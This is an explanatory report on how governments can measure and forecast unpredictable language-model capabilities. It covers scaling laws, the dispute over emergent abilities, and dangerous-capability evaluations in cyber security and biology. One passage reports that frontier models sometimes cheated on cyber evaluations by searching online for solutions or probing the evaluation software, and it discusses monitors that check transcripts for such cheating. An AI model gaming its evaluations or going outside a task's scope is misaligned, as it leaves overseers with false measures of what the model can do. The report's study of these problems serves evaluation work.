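# Preparing governments for unpredictable language-model capabilities: measurement, forecasting and response

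## What an unpredictable capability is and why governments care

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and so do agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks with little supervision. Developers do not know in advance everything a new model will be able to do. Some of the abilities that surprised them were harmless, such as adding three-digit numbers. But an ability to break into computer networks could be used to cause harm, and a government may have to respond to it before anyone has measured it well.

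A capability is something a model can do when a competent person prompts and equips it, whether or not anyone has seen it done. A model can have a capability for months before anybody notices. A capability is unpredictable if observers could not have foreseen it with the knowledge and methods they had, so unpredictability depends on the observers as well as the model. An explainer by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes such developments as "neither magical nor inexplicable", but people have limited means of predicting them.

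### How a model gets its abilities

A new model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of parameters, which start as random numbers. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the function. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

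In the next stage, post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Developers may then connect the model to a web browser, a memory or a program that runs code.

A language model's abilities are "discovered, not designed", in a phrase that CSET quotes. Programmers specify how the model's parameters change in response to data. The trained model has learned that apples grow on trees and how English grammar works, although no programmer entered either. What it has learned is stored in numbers that no one can read the way an engineer reads a circuit diagram, so developers find out what the model can do much as an outsider would, by giving it tasks and looking at the results.

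### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

One thing developers can forecast is the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text; lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it falls along a smooth curve as developers scale up training. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), gives the relation in this form:

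$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and $L(C)$ is the model's loss after training. $L_{\infty}$ is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, since no amount of training makes ordinary text perfectly predictable. The positive constant $A$ sets how far the curve sits above $L_{\infty}$, and the positive exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls as compute grows. Researchers estimate all three constants from small models and use them to predict the loss of a large one.

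The exponent is small, at about 0.05 for compute in Kaplan and colleagues' version of the law, which had no floor. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. Later work has replaced their exact figures. The law is a fitted curve, reliable only over the range where people have checked it, but within that range it can work very well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

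But a government wants to know whether a model can, for example, find security holes in a bank's software, and the loss does not reveal that. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) called it paradoxical that the overall loss is predictable while specific abilities are not. One of their examples is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a model that OpenAI trained in several sizes. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the version with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Anyone who had only the smaller versions would have seen scores near zero and no trend to extrapolate.

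The two findings are compatible because the loss is an average over a very broad range of text. Sums make up a tiny share of that text, so a model can go from very bad to good at them while the average barely changes. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a particular day. They acknowledge that it is unclear when or why an ability will jump, and the comparison does not explain this.

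The predictability of overall performance also matters for policy. A developer that can estimate how much better a larger model will be overall can justify the cost of training it, and Ganguli and colleagues expected this to drive rapid development. Companies therefore have sound commercial reasons to build the next model even though they don't know which specific capabilities it will have.

### Two meanings of "emergence"

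Researchers and journalists often call such abilities "emergent", a word with two meanings that they sometimes confuse. In the study of complex systems, emergence means that the behaviour of a whole is hard to work out from its parts. Nobody could foresee what an ant colony does by studying single ants, whereas engineers design each part of a car to have a known effect on the rest. In this older sense every ability of a language model is emergent, including the ones that everybody expected, so the word does not distinguish the abilities that are hard to predict.

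The newer meaning concerns model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and added that nobody can predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models. As CSET points out, their one-line definition leaves out suddenness, although they plainly did not mean to include abilities that grow gradually. In current use, an emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and that appears in larger models suddenly and without anyone having predicted it. Researchers still dispute how many of these jumps are real and how many come from the way people score the tests. Neither meaning supports the claim, which CSET traces to the American television programme *60 Minutes*, that AI systems are "teaching themselves" unexpected skills.

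*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that the newer meaning of "emergent" describes the shape of a graph and leaves out the mechanism inside the model. A laboratory that had only trained large models would never have seen small ones fail, so the same ability would not look emergent. This seems right as a criticism of the science. The shape of the graph still matters to governments for a practical reason, because a jump in ability gives them little or no warning, while a gradual rise gives some.

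### Four kinds of surprise

A jump in capability with scale is only one way a model can surprise people. Four kinds of surprise are worth distinguishing because a method that prevents one may do nothing about the others.

In the simplest kind of unpredictable capability, people run an existing test on each new model and get a score far from what anyone forecast, as happened with three-digit addition. Even the direction of a trend can mislead. OpenAI describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, which checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds instead of by how it turned out. Accuracy fell as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

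Other abilities are discovered only after training, when someone finds a better way to use the model. CSET's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to think step by step. This can make the model much better at mathematics without changing its parameters. Tools, further training and extra computing time per answer can have similar effects. A test at release may therefore understate what people can do with the same model a year later. This particularly weakens the rules some governments use to select models for closer attention based on training compute. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model's abilities by using more compute when it runs, which these rules do not count.

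An ability can also go unnoticed because nobody tests for it. Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately by asking language models to predict, from short descriptions of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which ones would offend again. Courts have used a commercial algorithm called COMPAS for such predictions, and the researchers thought that no one should use a language model for them. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for COMPAS. It was also biased. When the description mentioned race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting a new offence was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Accuracy rose with model size without any dramatic leap, so a better theory of sudden jumps would not have helped anyone notice the ability.

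Finally, a model can have effects in the world that people had no reason to expect from its known scores. Bengio and colleagues describe a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent on complex coding tasks, though the programmers believed the tools were speeding them up. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained models further to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) stayed close to those of the original models. The scores overstated usefulness in the first case and understated danger in the second, so a government has no simple correction to apply to a benchmark result.

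The four overlap. Arithmetic is an example of an unforecast score, but Bengio and colleagues also report that models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. An ability can appear to come from a new model or from a new prompt, depending on which one testers tried first.

### Why this is a problem for governments

New models arrive faster than protections against them. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve markedly from month to month, whereas major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. In 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' computer security tasks.

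Technical defences can lag as well. On 2 December 2026, the US government stated that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some current cryptographic systems. A few days later, two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, disclosed that they had independently discovered flaws in encryption methods that keep internet traffic secure, according to *AISN #87*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A company needs to train a model only once to gain such an ability, but replacing encryption means changing software and equipment in many places owned by different organisations.

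A government needs lead time, the interval between a warning of a capability and the moment that capability can do harm. It can sometimes gain a little. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities, and launched it publicly on 9 July. Such an arrangement can delay a release, but a law or a new standard still takes years.

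Good evidence also takes a long time to gather. CSET cites an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that tested whether a language model helped people plan biological attacks. Teams with and without the model spent hundreds of hours drawing up plans. Designing and running trials of this kind on GPT-4 took almost a year from the model's release, so a government that waited for the results would have learned about a model that was no longer new.

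Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The first edition of the review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had already tied the dilemma to the unpredictability of advances as well as their pace. Unpredictability makes the dilemma worse because it removes the option of waiting for early signs. The definition leaves open whether a government should then lean towards acting early.

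CSET argues for more research because better measurement and forecasting would ease the dilemma. It identifies three gaps: new training and prompting techniques keep disrupting forecasts, it is hard to devise in advance gradual measures that would predict a sudden ability, and no one can predict a capability that no one thought to measure. CSET also asks for work on predicting real-world impact as well as scores. In September 2022, Anthropic's memo for policymakers, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), had already recommended research into abrupt jumps and better public tools for evaluating models. Nearly four years later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes evaluation, impact assessment and prediction.

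Such research informs public decisions in stages. Testers measure what present models can do, and forecasters use the results to estimate what later models will do. Analysts then judge how much harm an ability would cause, given who could use it and what stands in their way. Finally, a public body decides whether to legislate, restrict a release, pay for defences or wait. The four surprises affect different stages. Abilities that nobody tested for, or that someone unlocks after training, make the measurement wrong before forecasting begins. A score that nobody predicted is a failure of forecasting. An unexpected effect in the world can follow even when both the measurement and the forecast were right. Some failures of each kind will probably persist however much research governments fund, so governments also need preparations that would be useful even if the forecast is wrong.

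## How steady improvement can look like a sudden jump

A test score that leaps from almost nothing to 80 per cent can mean that the model changed abruptly, or that it improved steadily under a scoring rule that did not register the early gains. Researchers have argued about this since 2022.

### The jumps Wei and colleagues found

Wei and colleagues gathered published results for several families of models and plotted test scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. On their graphs, an emergent ability appears as a flat line at the level of random guessing, followed by a steep rise.

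One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did substantially better. Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than guessing on it, even at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame, but Google's PaLM later beat guessing at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, showing that a larger model of broadly the same design could succeed.

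These thresholds vary between models. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, includes 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat random guessing although GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data as one possible reason. A government therefore cannot assume that the size at which a dangerous ability appeared in one developer's models will also apply to another's.

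### Scoring without partial credit

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how the tests are scored. A language model predicts text one piece, or token, at a time. Suppose the correct answer is ten tokens long and the test awards a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, it earns the point with probability $p^{10}$.

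| Chance $p$ that each token is right | Average number right out of 10 | Chance that all 10 are right | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% | about 1 in a billion |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% | 0.12% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | 74% |

Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three mistakes per answer and adds 11 points to the model's score. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 removes only one and a half more mistakes but adds 49 points.

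The connection with scaling laws is direct. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. For an answer of $k$ tokens, each with loss $\ell$,

$$\text{chance of a fully correct answer} = p^{k} = e^{-k\ell}$$

If $\ell$ falls smoothly as developers scale up training, the score barely moves while $k\ell$ is large. Nearly all of the rise comes after $k\ell$ falls to about 3, where the score is 5 per cent. Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true success rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 90 per cent chance of getting every question wrong, which would make it look like a model that has learned nothing.

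Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact scoring, performance on longer answers showed the familiar jump. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, and the improvement was steady. When they used exact scoring again with many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

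Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at abilities on BIG-Bench that other researchers had labelled emergent. More than 92 per cent of the cases appeared under two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice rule that checks only whether the option the model rates most likely is correct. This shows where the jumps occurred, but not that the rules caused them. Better evidence comes from LaMDA, a Google model whose outputs were public. Its jumps disappeared when Schaeffer's team replaced the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the right answer. They could not repeat the test on PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because the companies had kept those models private.

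Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, warning that exact matching "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still close to chance. But this did not let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

### Harmful tasks with many steps

The arithmetic applies to any task that fails if a single step fails. Breaking into a company's network might take 30 steps, from finding a way in to copying the data out. According to the last column of the table, a model that succeeds at 80 per cent of these steps would complete about one attack in 800, while a model that succeeds at 95 per cent would complete one in five. A tester who ran the full attack 20 times with each model would probably see no successes from the weaker one and about four from the stronger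 one.

Real attacks do not follow the formula exactly. An attacker who notices that a step has failed can often try it again. If each step works 80 per cent of the time and the model gets one independent retry per step, the success rate per step rises to 96 per cent, and the chance of completing all 30 steps rises from 0.12 to 29 per cent, with no change to the model. Even without retries, an attacker who tried 1,000 similar targets would have about a 71 per cent chance of at least one success. However, a failed step may alert the defender and end the attack.

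Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to ask how long a task a model can complete. With a constant chance $p$ of getting each step right and no correction of mistakes, the number of steps that it completes with probability $s$ is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For an even chance of completing the whole task, $s$ is 0.5. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time can manage about 69 steps at that success rate, and one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time can manage about 693. On a test of single steps, the second model would score less than one percentage point higher.

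The researchers then tested how far the assumption of a constant $p$ holds. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked it to keep a running total as they named one word after another. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, was almost perfect on the first step, yet its chance of still having the right total fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. Accuracy dropped as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their input contained their own earlier ones. Applying the formula to accuracy on a single step would have greatly overestimated this model's performance. The formula explains why small gains can matter so much, but it is a poor substitute for testing the long task.

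### What the scoring explanation leaves open

The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters because, as CSET points out, a model that can almost do a task may be little more useful than one that cannot do it at all. This is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that a smoother measure can underlie the abrupt one and predict it. Partial success is more useful when a skilled person can finish what the model started.

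CSET also observes that researchers devised the smooth measures after they had seen the jumps. Explaining a known curve is much easier than choosing the right measure beforehand, and some tasks have no obvious measure. Answers to three-digit sums can be scored digit by digit, but CSET doubts that anyone could easily find a continuous measure to show at what scale a model becomes a significant help in planning a biological attack. A plan that is nine-tenths complete can still fail because the missing part is essential.

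Even where partial credit exists, it may measure the wrong thing. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines a task in which models recover a word from its scrambled letters. Exact-match scores jump with scale, while token edit distance, the partial-credit measure, improves at first and then goes flat. Edit distance is also similar for easy and hard words and correlates only weakly with getting the word right, so forecasters could have learned little about the ability from it.

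The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so multiplying the probabilities of several tokens can't explain a sudden jump in accuracy on these tests. Schaeffer and colleagues argue instead that the model's probability for the correct option rises gradually, without affecting the score until it overtakes the others. Tests on some benchmarks have not supported this explanation.

### Thresholds in the loss itself

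In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same body of text and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 benchmarks, regardless of size. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese examination, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematics word problems, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, when scores began to climb.

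Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on the two examinations with continuous measures. The probability that models gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved before that threshold, but never past 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. So some of the smooth improvement in a Brier score may come from models learning to spread their guesses evenly, which doesn't make them better at answering the questions.

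Their curves show scores rising gradually past the threshold, not leaping as the word "emergence" suggests. Extrapolation still fails, because the flat part of the curve gives no sign of the rise to come. A developer who knew the threshold could use a scaling law to work out how much compute would reach it, but people learn where a threshold lies only after some model has crossed it. The figure of 2.2 also does not transfer between companies, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

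Experiments on small models suggest that some thresholds are real. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models of different sizes gained the ability to resume a sequence from earlier in their input at about the same loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports several continuous measures changing abruptly at the same point in training. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve with fewer than a certain number of layers (the stages through which it processes its input), whatever scoring rule is used. However, these tasks are artificial, and the results do not show how many of the abilities that worry governments behave the same way.

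Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both camps. They trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, they split into one group that had mostly learned to add the longer numbers and another that had mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. But anyone who trained only one model per size, as developers normally do, could see either a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on which seeds they happened to use.

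The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on loss. They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset part of the model at random 80 times, each time retraining it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When those questions made up 10 per cent of the mix, some versions never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and scored close to zero, while the rest scored 25 per cent or more. Nobody can afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times to check whether it behaves like this. If it does, even a perfect forecast of some abilities would be a probability, and two runs of the same training plan could produce models with different abilities.

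### Reinforcement learning and reasoning models

Most of the 2022 evidence concerned models that had simply learned to predict more text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn when it had to answer straight away. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed more than 100. Forecasters could not have predicted this gain from a graph of ability against pre-training compute.

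Some such gains fit Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic well. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on single operations in unfamiliar systems of algebra, then tested them on problems that combined two to five operations. In their five-step example, a model that gets each step right 30 per cent of the time solves the whole problem 0.24 per cent of the time, and a tester who makes 128 attempts will probably see only failures. If training raises the figure to 70 per cent per step, the model solves the problem 17 per cent of the time, without training on any combined problems. In the experiments, the product of the single-step accuracies predicted success on the combined problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. This should help forecasters, provided they know which steps a task needs and can test each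 one separately.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a case that gave much less warning. They rewrote puzzles from *Manufactoria*, an old computer game about sorting robots, in a programming notation that no model could have seen. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, because it never produced one. The researchers then gave partial credit for each check that a program passed. This score rose for about 100 training steps and then levelled off, when the rate of complete solutions was still below 0.01 per cent.

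Starting from a checkpoint in that run, the researchers went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles. Then it suddenly found a working strategy, and by the end it could solve practically all of them. The researchers already had a smooth measure and were watching it. The breakthrough depended on that measure, but its plateau gave no sign that success was near.

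*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical account of such plateaus. When training mixes short and long problems, practice on the short ones keeps improving the model's internal mechanisms even after it has mastered them, while its reward on the long ones stays near zero. Once the model can complete long solutions reliably enough to earn rewards, it improves at them within a few rounds of training. An outside evaluator who tests the model shortly before and shortly after that point may get results that look as if they came from different systems, even though the model received very little extra compute between the tests.

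### How the dispute reached Congress

In December 2023 the Democratic and Republican leaders of the House Science Committee and two of its subcommittees wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. They urged care in funding AI safety research, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023). CSET reports that the committee described the findings of Wei and colleagues as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis", a reference to the work of Schaeffer and colleagues.

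That went well beyond what Schaeffer and colleagues had shown. Their limitations section states that nothing in the paper should be read as claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities. The jumps in exact-match scores were real and reproducible, and no one had forecast them. The paper challenged the inference from a jump in the score to an equally abrupt change in the model. The committee's reading is understandable, however, because the publicity made stronger claims than the paper did. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", and the article suggested that readers could perhaps stop worrying.

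Improvement that is smooth on some metric can still come as a surprise. A smooth curve gives warning only if someone has chosen the measure beforehand, applied it to earlier models, and worked out how it relates to the outcome that matters. Schaeffer himself acknowledged the difficulty in the title of a later paper he led, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Researchers have made progress on narrow problems. For example, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports successfully predicting when one simple pattern-copying mechanism would appear during training. But Bengio and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot yet tell whether new methods will make emergence easier to forecast in general.

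Even a good smooth measure can leave a government facing a wide range of possible outcomes. Suppose forecasters predict that next year's model will succeed at 95 per cent of the steps in a 30-step attack, and are confident to within two percentage points. That would be an excellent forecast by the standards of the field, but the model would complete 11 per cent of attacks if the true figure were 93 per cent and 40 per cent if it were 97 per cent.

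## Measuring what a model can do today

For governments, the most important tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 leading models since November 2023. AISI released its first public analysis of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report gives enough detail to follow an evaluation from start to finish.

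### From a threat to a score

Evaluators begin by choosing a threat, such as a model breaking into a company's network on behalf of a criminal. They cannot test this on a real company, so they build tasks that need the same skills. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to find a hidden string of characters, the flag. In a cyber range, it must work its way through a whole simulated network. "The Last Ones", a range in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

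In biology and chemistry, AISI asks models to answer open-ended questions, write laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions) and advise on experiments that have gone wrong. Some tasks closely match a specific threat. For example, some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish only part of their methods, partly to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can reconstruct such tools from limited public information. If they can, withholding part of the methods gives little protection.

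Next, people have to take the test, because a model's score means little without a comparison. Specialists with PhDs or equivalent experience got 38 per cent of AISI's biology questions right and 48 per cent of the chemistry questions. Cyber tasks are rated by the experience or time a person would need to complete them. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute had timed human experts on over a third of its tasks by May 2026 and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

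The evaluators then try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They write instructions, choose tools and build a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run commands or split up a long job. They also set a token budget, which limits how much the model can read and write. Developers sometimes give AISI a version without the usual safeguards, because evaluators learn little about whether a model can do a task if it refuses to try.

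Capture-the-flag tasks are simple to score because the model either finds the flag or does not. Laboratory protocols are harder to score. AISI has a language model mark them out of 10, with a mark below 5 meaning that an essential component is missing. AISI checked the scale by trying selected protocols in a laboratory.

Finally, the evaluators estimate how far chance could have affected the score. In the *Trends Report*, each model normally attempted each task 10 times. AISI worked out the success rate on every task, averaged these rates, and calculated the standard error of the average:

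$$\text{SEM} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the success rates and $n$ is the number of tasks. If a model always solves about half of 25 tasks and never solves the others, its score is 50 per cent with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The 95 per cent range therefore runs from roughly 30 to 70 per cent. Attempting each task 100 times instead of 10 would not narrow this range, but using four times as many tasks would halve it. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that helps evaluators use their computing budget where results are still uncertain. These calculations do not account for errors in the test itself, such as a poor scaffold or leaked answers.

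### What AISI found

| Test | Human comparison | Earlier models | Best models in the *Trends Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | 1–3 years' experience | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% |
| Expert-level cyber tasks | At least 10 years' experience | None solved before 2025 | First tasks solved in 2025 |
| Biology questions | Specialists scored 38% | About 23% in 2022 | About 61% |
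| Laboratory troubleshooting | Specialists scored 44% | Below specialists until mid-2024 | Over 80% |

The last two results are less impressive than AISI's wording suggests. AISI says models scored "up to 60%" and "almost 90%" above the experts, but these are relative gains on tests that the experts mostly failed, and the best model still got about four in ten of the biology questions wrong. Models also failed at some longer tasks. They could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to assemble a complete design. On one cyber range with nine flags, they increasingly found the first but rarely the second or third.

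In cyber security, models soon overcame such failures. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73 per cent of the time and became the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, tested with their cyber safeguards off, solved it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

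The latest biology results are less dramatic. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the same model before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct step up in ability. The report also shows how little time outside testers get. SecureBio received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

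### Why failure proves less than success

If a model completes a task once, it can do the task, at least under the conditions of the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have been unlucky. Suppose its true success rate is $p$ and its attempts are independent. The chance that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that $n$ failures leave open at 95 per cent confidence:

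$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Attempts | Highest true success rate still plausible after no successes | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 20 | 14% | 18% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |

A tester who sees a model fail all 20 attempts at a task cannot rule out a success rate of about 14 per cent. If the true rate is 1 per cent, all 20 attempts will probably fail, but a criminal who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most where each attempt takes little effort or money and failure does the attacker little harm.

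The number of different tasks also limits the conclusion. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 narrow tasks, of which only eight were at expert level. Even if those eight were a random sample of expert-level tasks, a model that solved none of them might still, by the same formula, be able to solve up to 31 per cent of all such tasks. Repeating the same eight tasks would not lower that limit.

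Small numbers of runs also make successes hard to compare. By May 2026, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 3 successes against 6 more than a third of the time. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy is compatible with a true success rate of about 78 per cent.

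A model's success on a test can be misleading if it found a shortcut. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined for cheating sometimes broke the rules or went outside the scope of a cyber task. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the evaluation software. AISI says its staff review transcripts by hand to make sure cheating has not inflated its published results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built a tool to search old transcripts for cheating.

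Transcripts can also reveal unfair failures. AISI points out that tests of agents depend on many pieces of software, any of which may contain a bug, and a model cannot pass a broken task. Automated monitors would reduce the work of checking transcripts, but researchers need to measure how often the monitors miss problems, for example by planting known bugs and examples of cheating in a set of transcripts.

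### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what evaluators get a model to do and what someone else could get it to do. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated the compute-equivalent gain from improvements to finished models, which is how much more training compute a developer would have needed to raise a benchmark score by the same amount. Most of the techniques they surveyed, including better prompts, tools and scaffolds, raised scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The figures come from an older generation of models and vary greatly by task, so they are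 a poor guide to what a given technique would add today.

AISI measured part of the gap in the *Trends Report*. Its staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a single model, changing its instructions, tools and structure. The model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. It reached a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the tokens it had needed with an unoptimised scaffold.

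Larger token budgets can raise a model's scores. AISI and the security company Irregular tested models released up to November 2025 and found that recent ones could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates rise by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubles. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that scores 5 per cent with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, a little over four and a half doublings that each add about 5 points. A regulator who saw only the lower score might conclude that the model was well short of a danger threshold.

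Attackers can afford the extra attempts. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testers pay more because they have to repeat many tasks many times.

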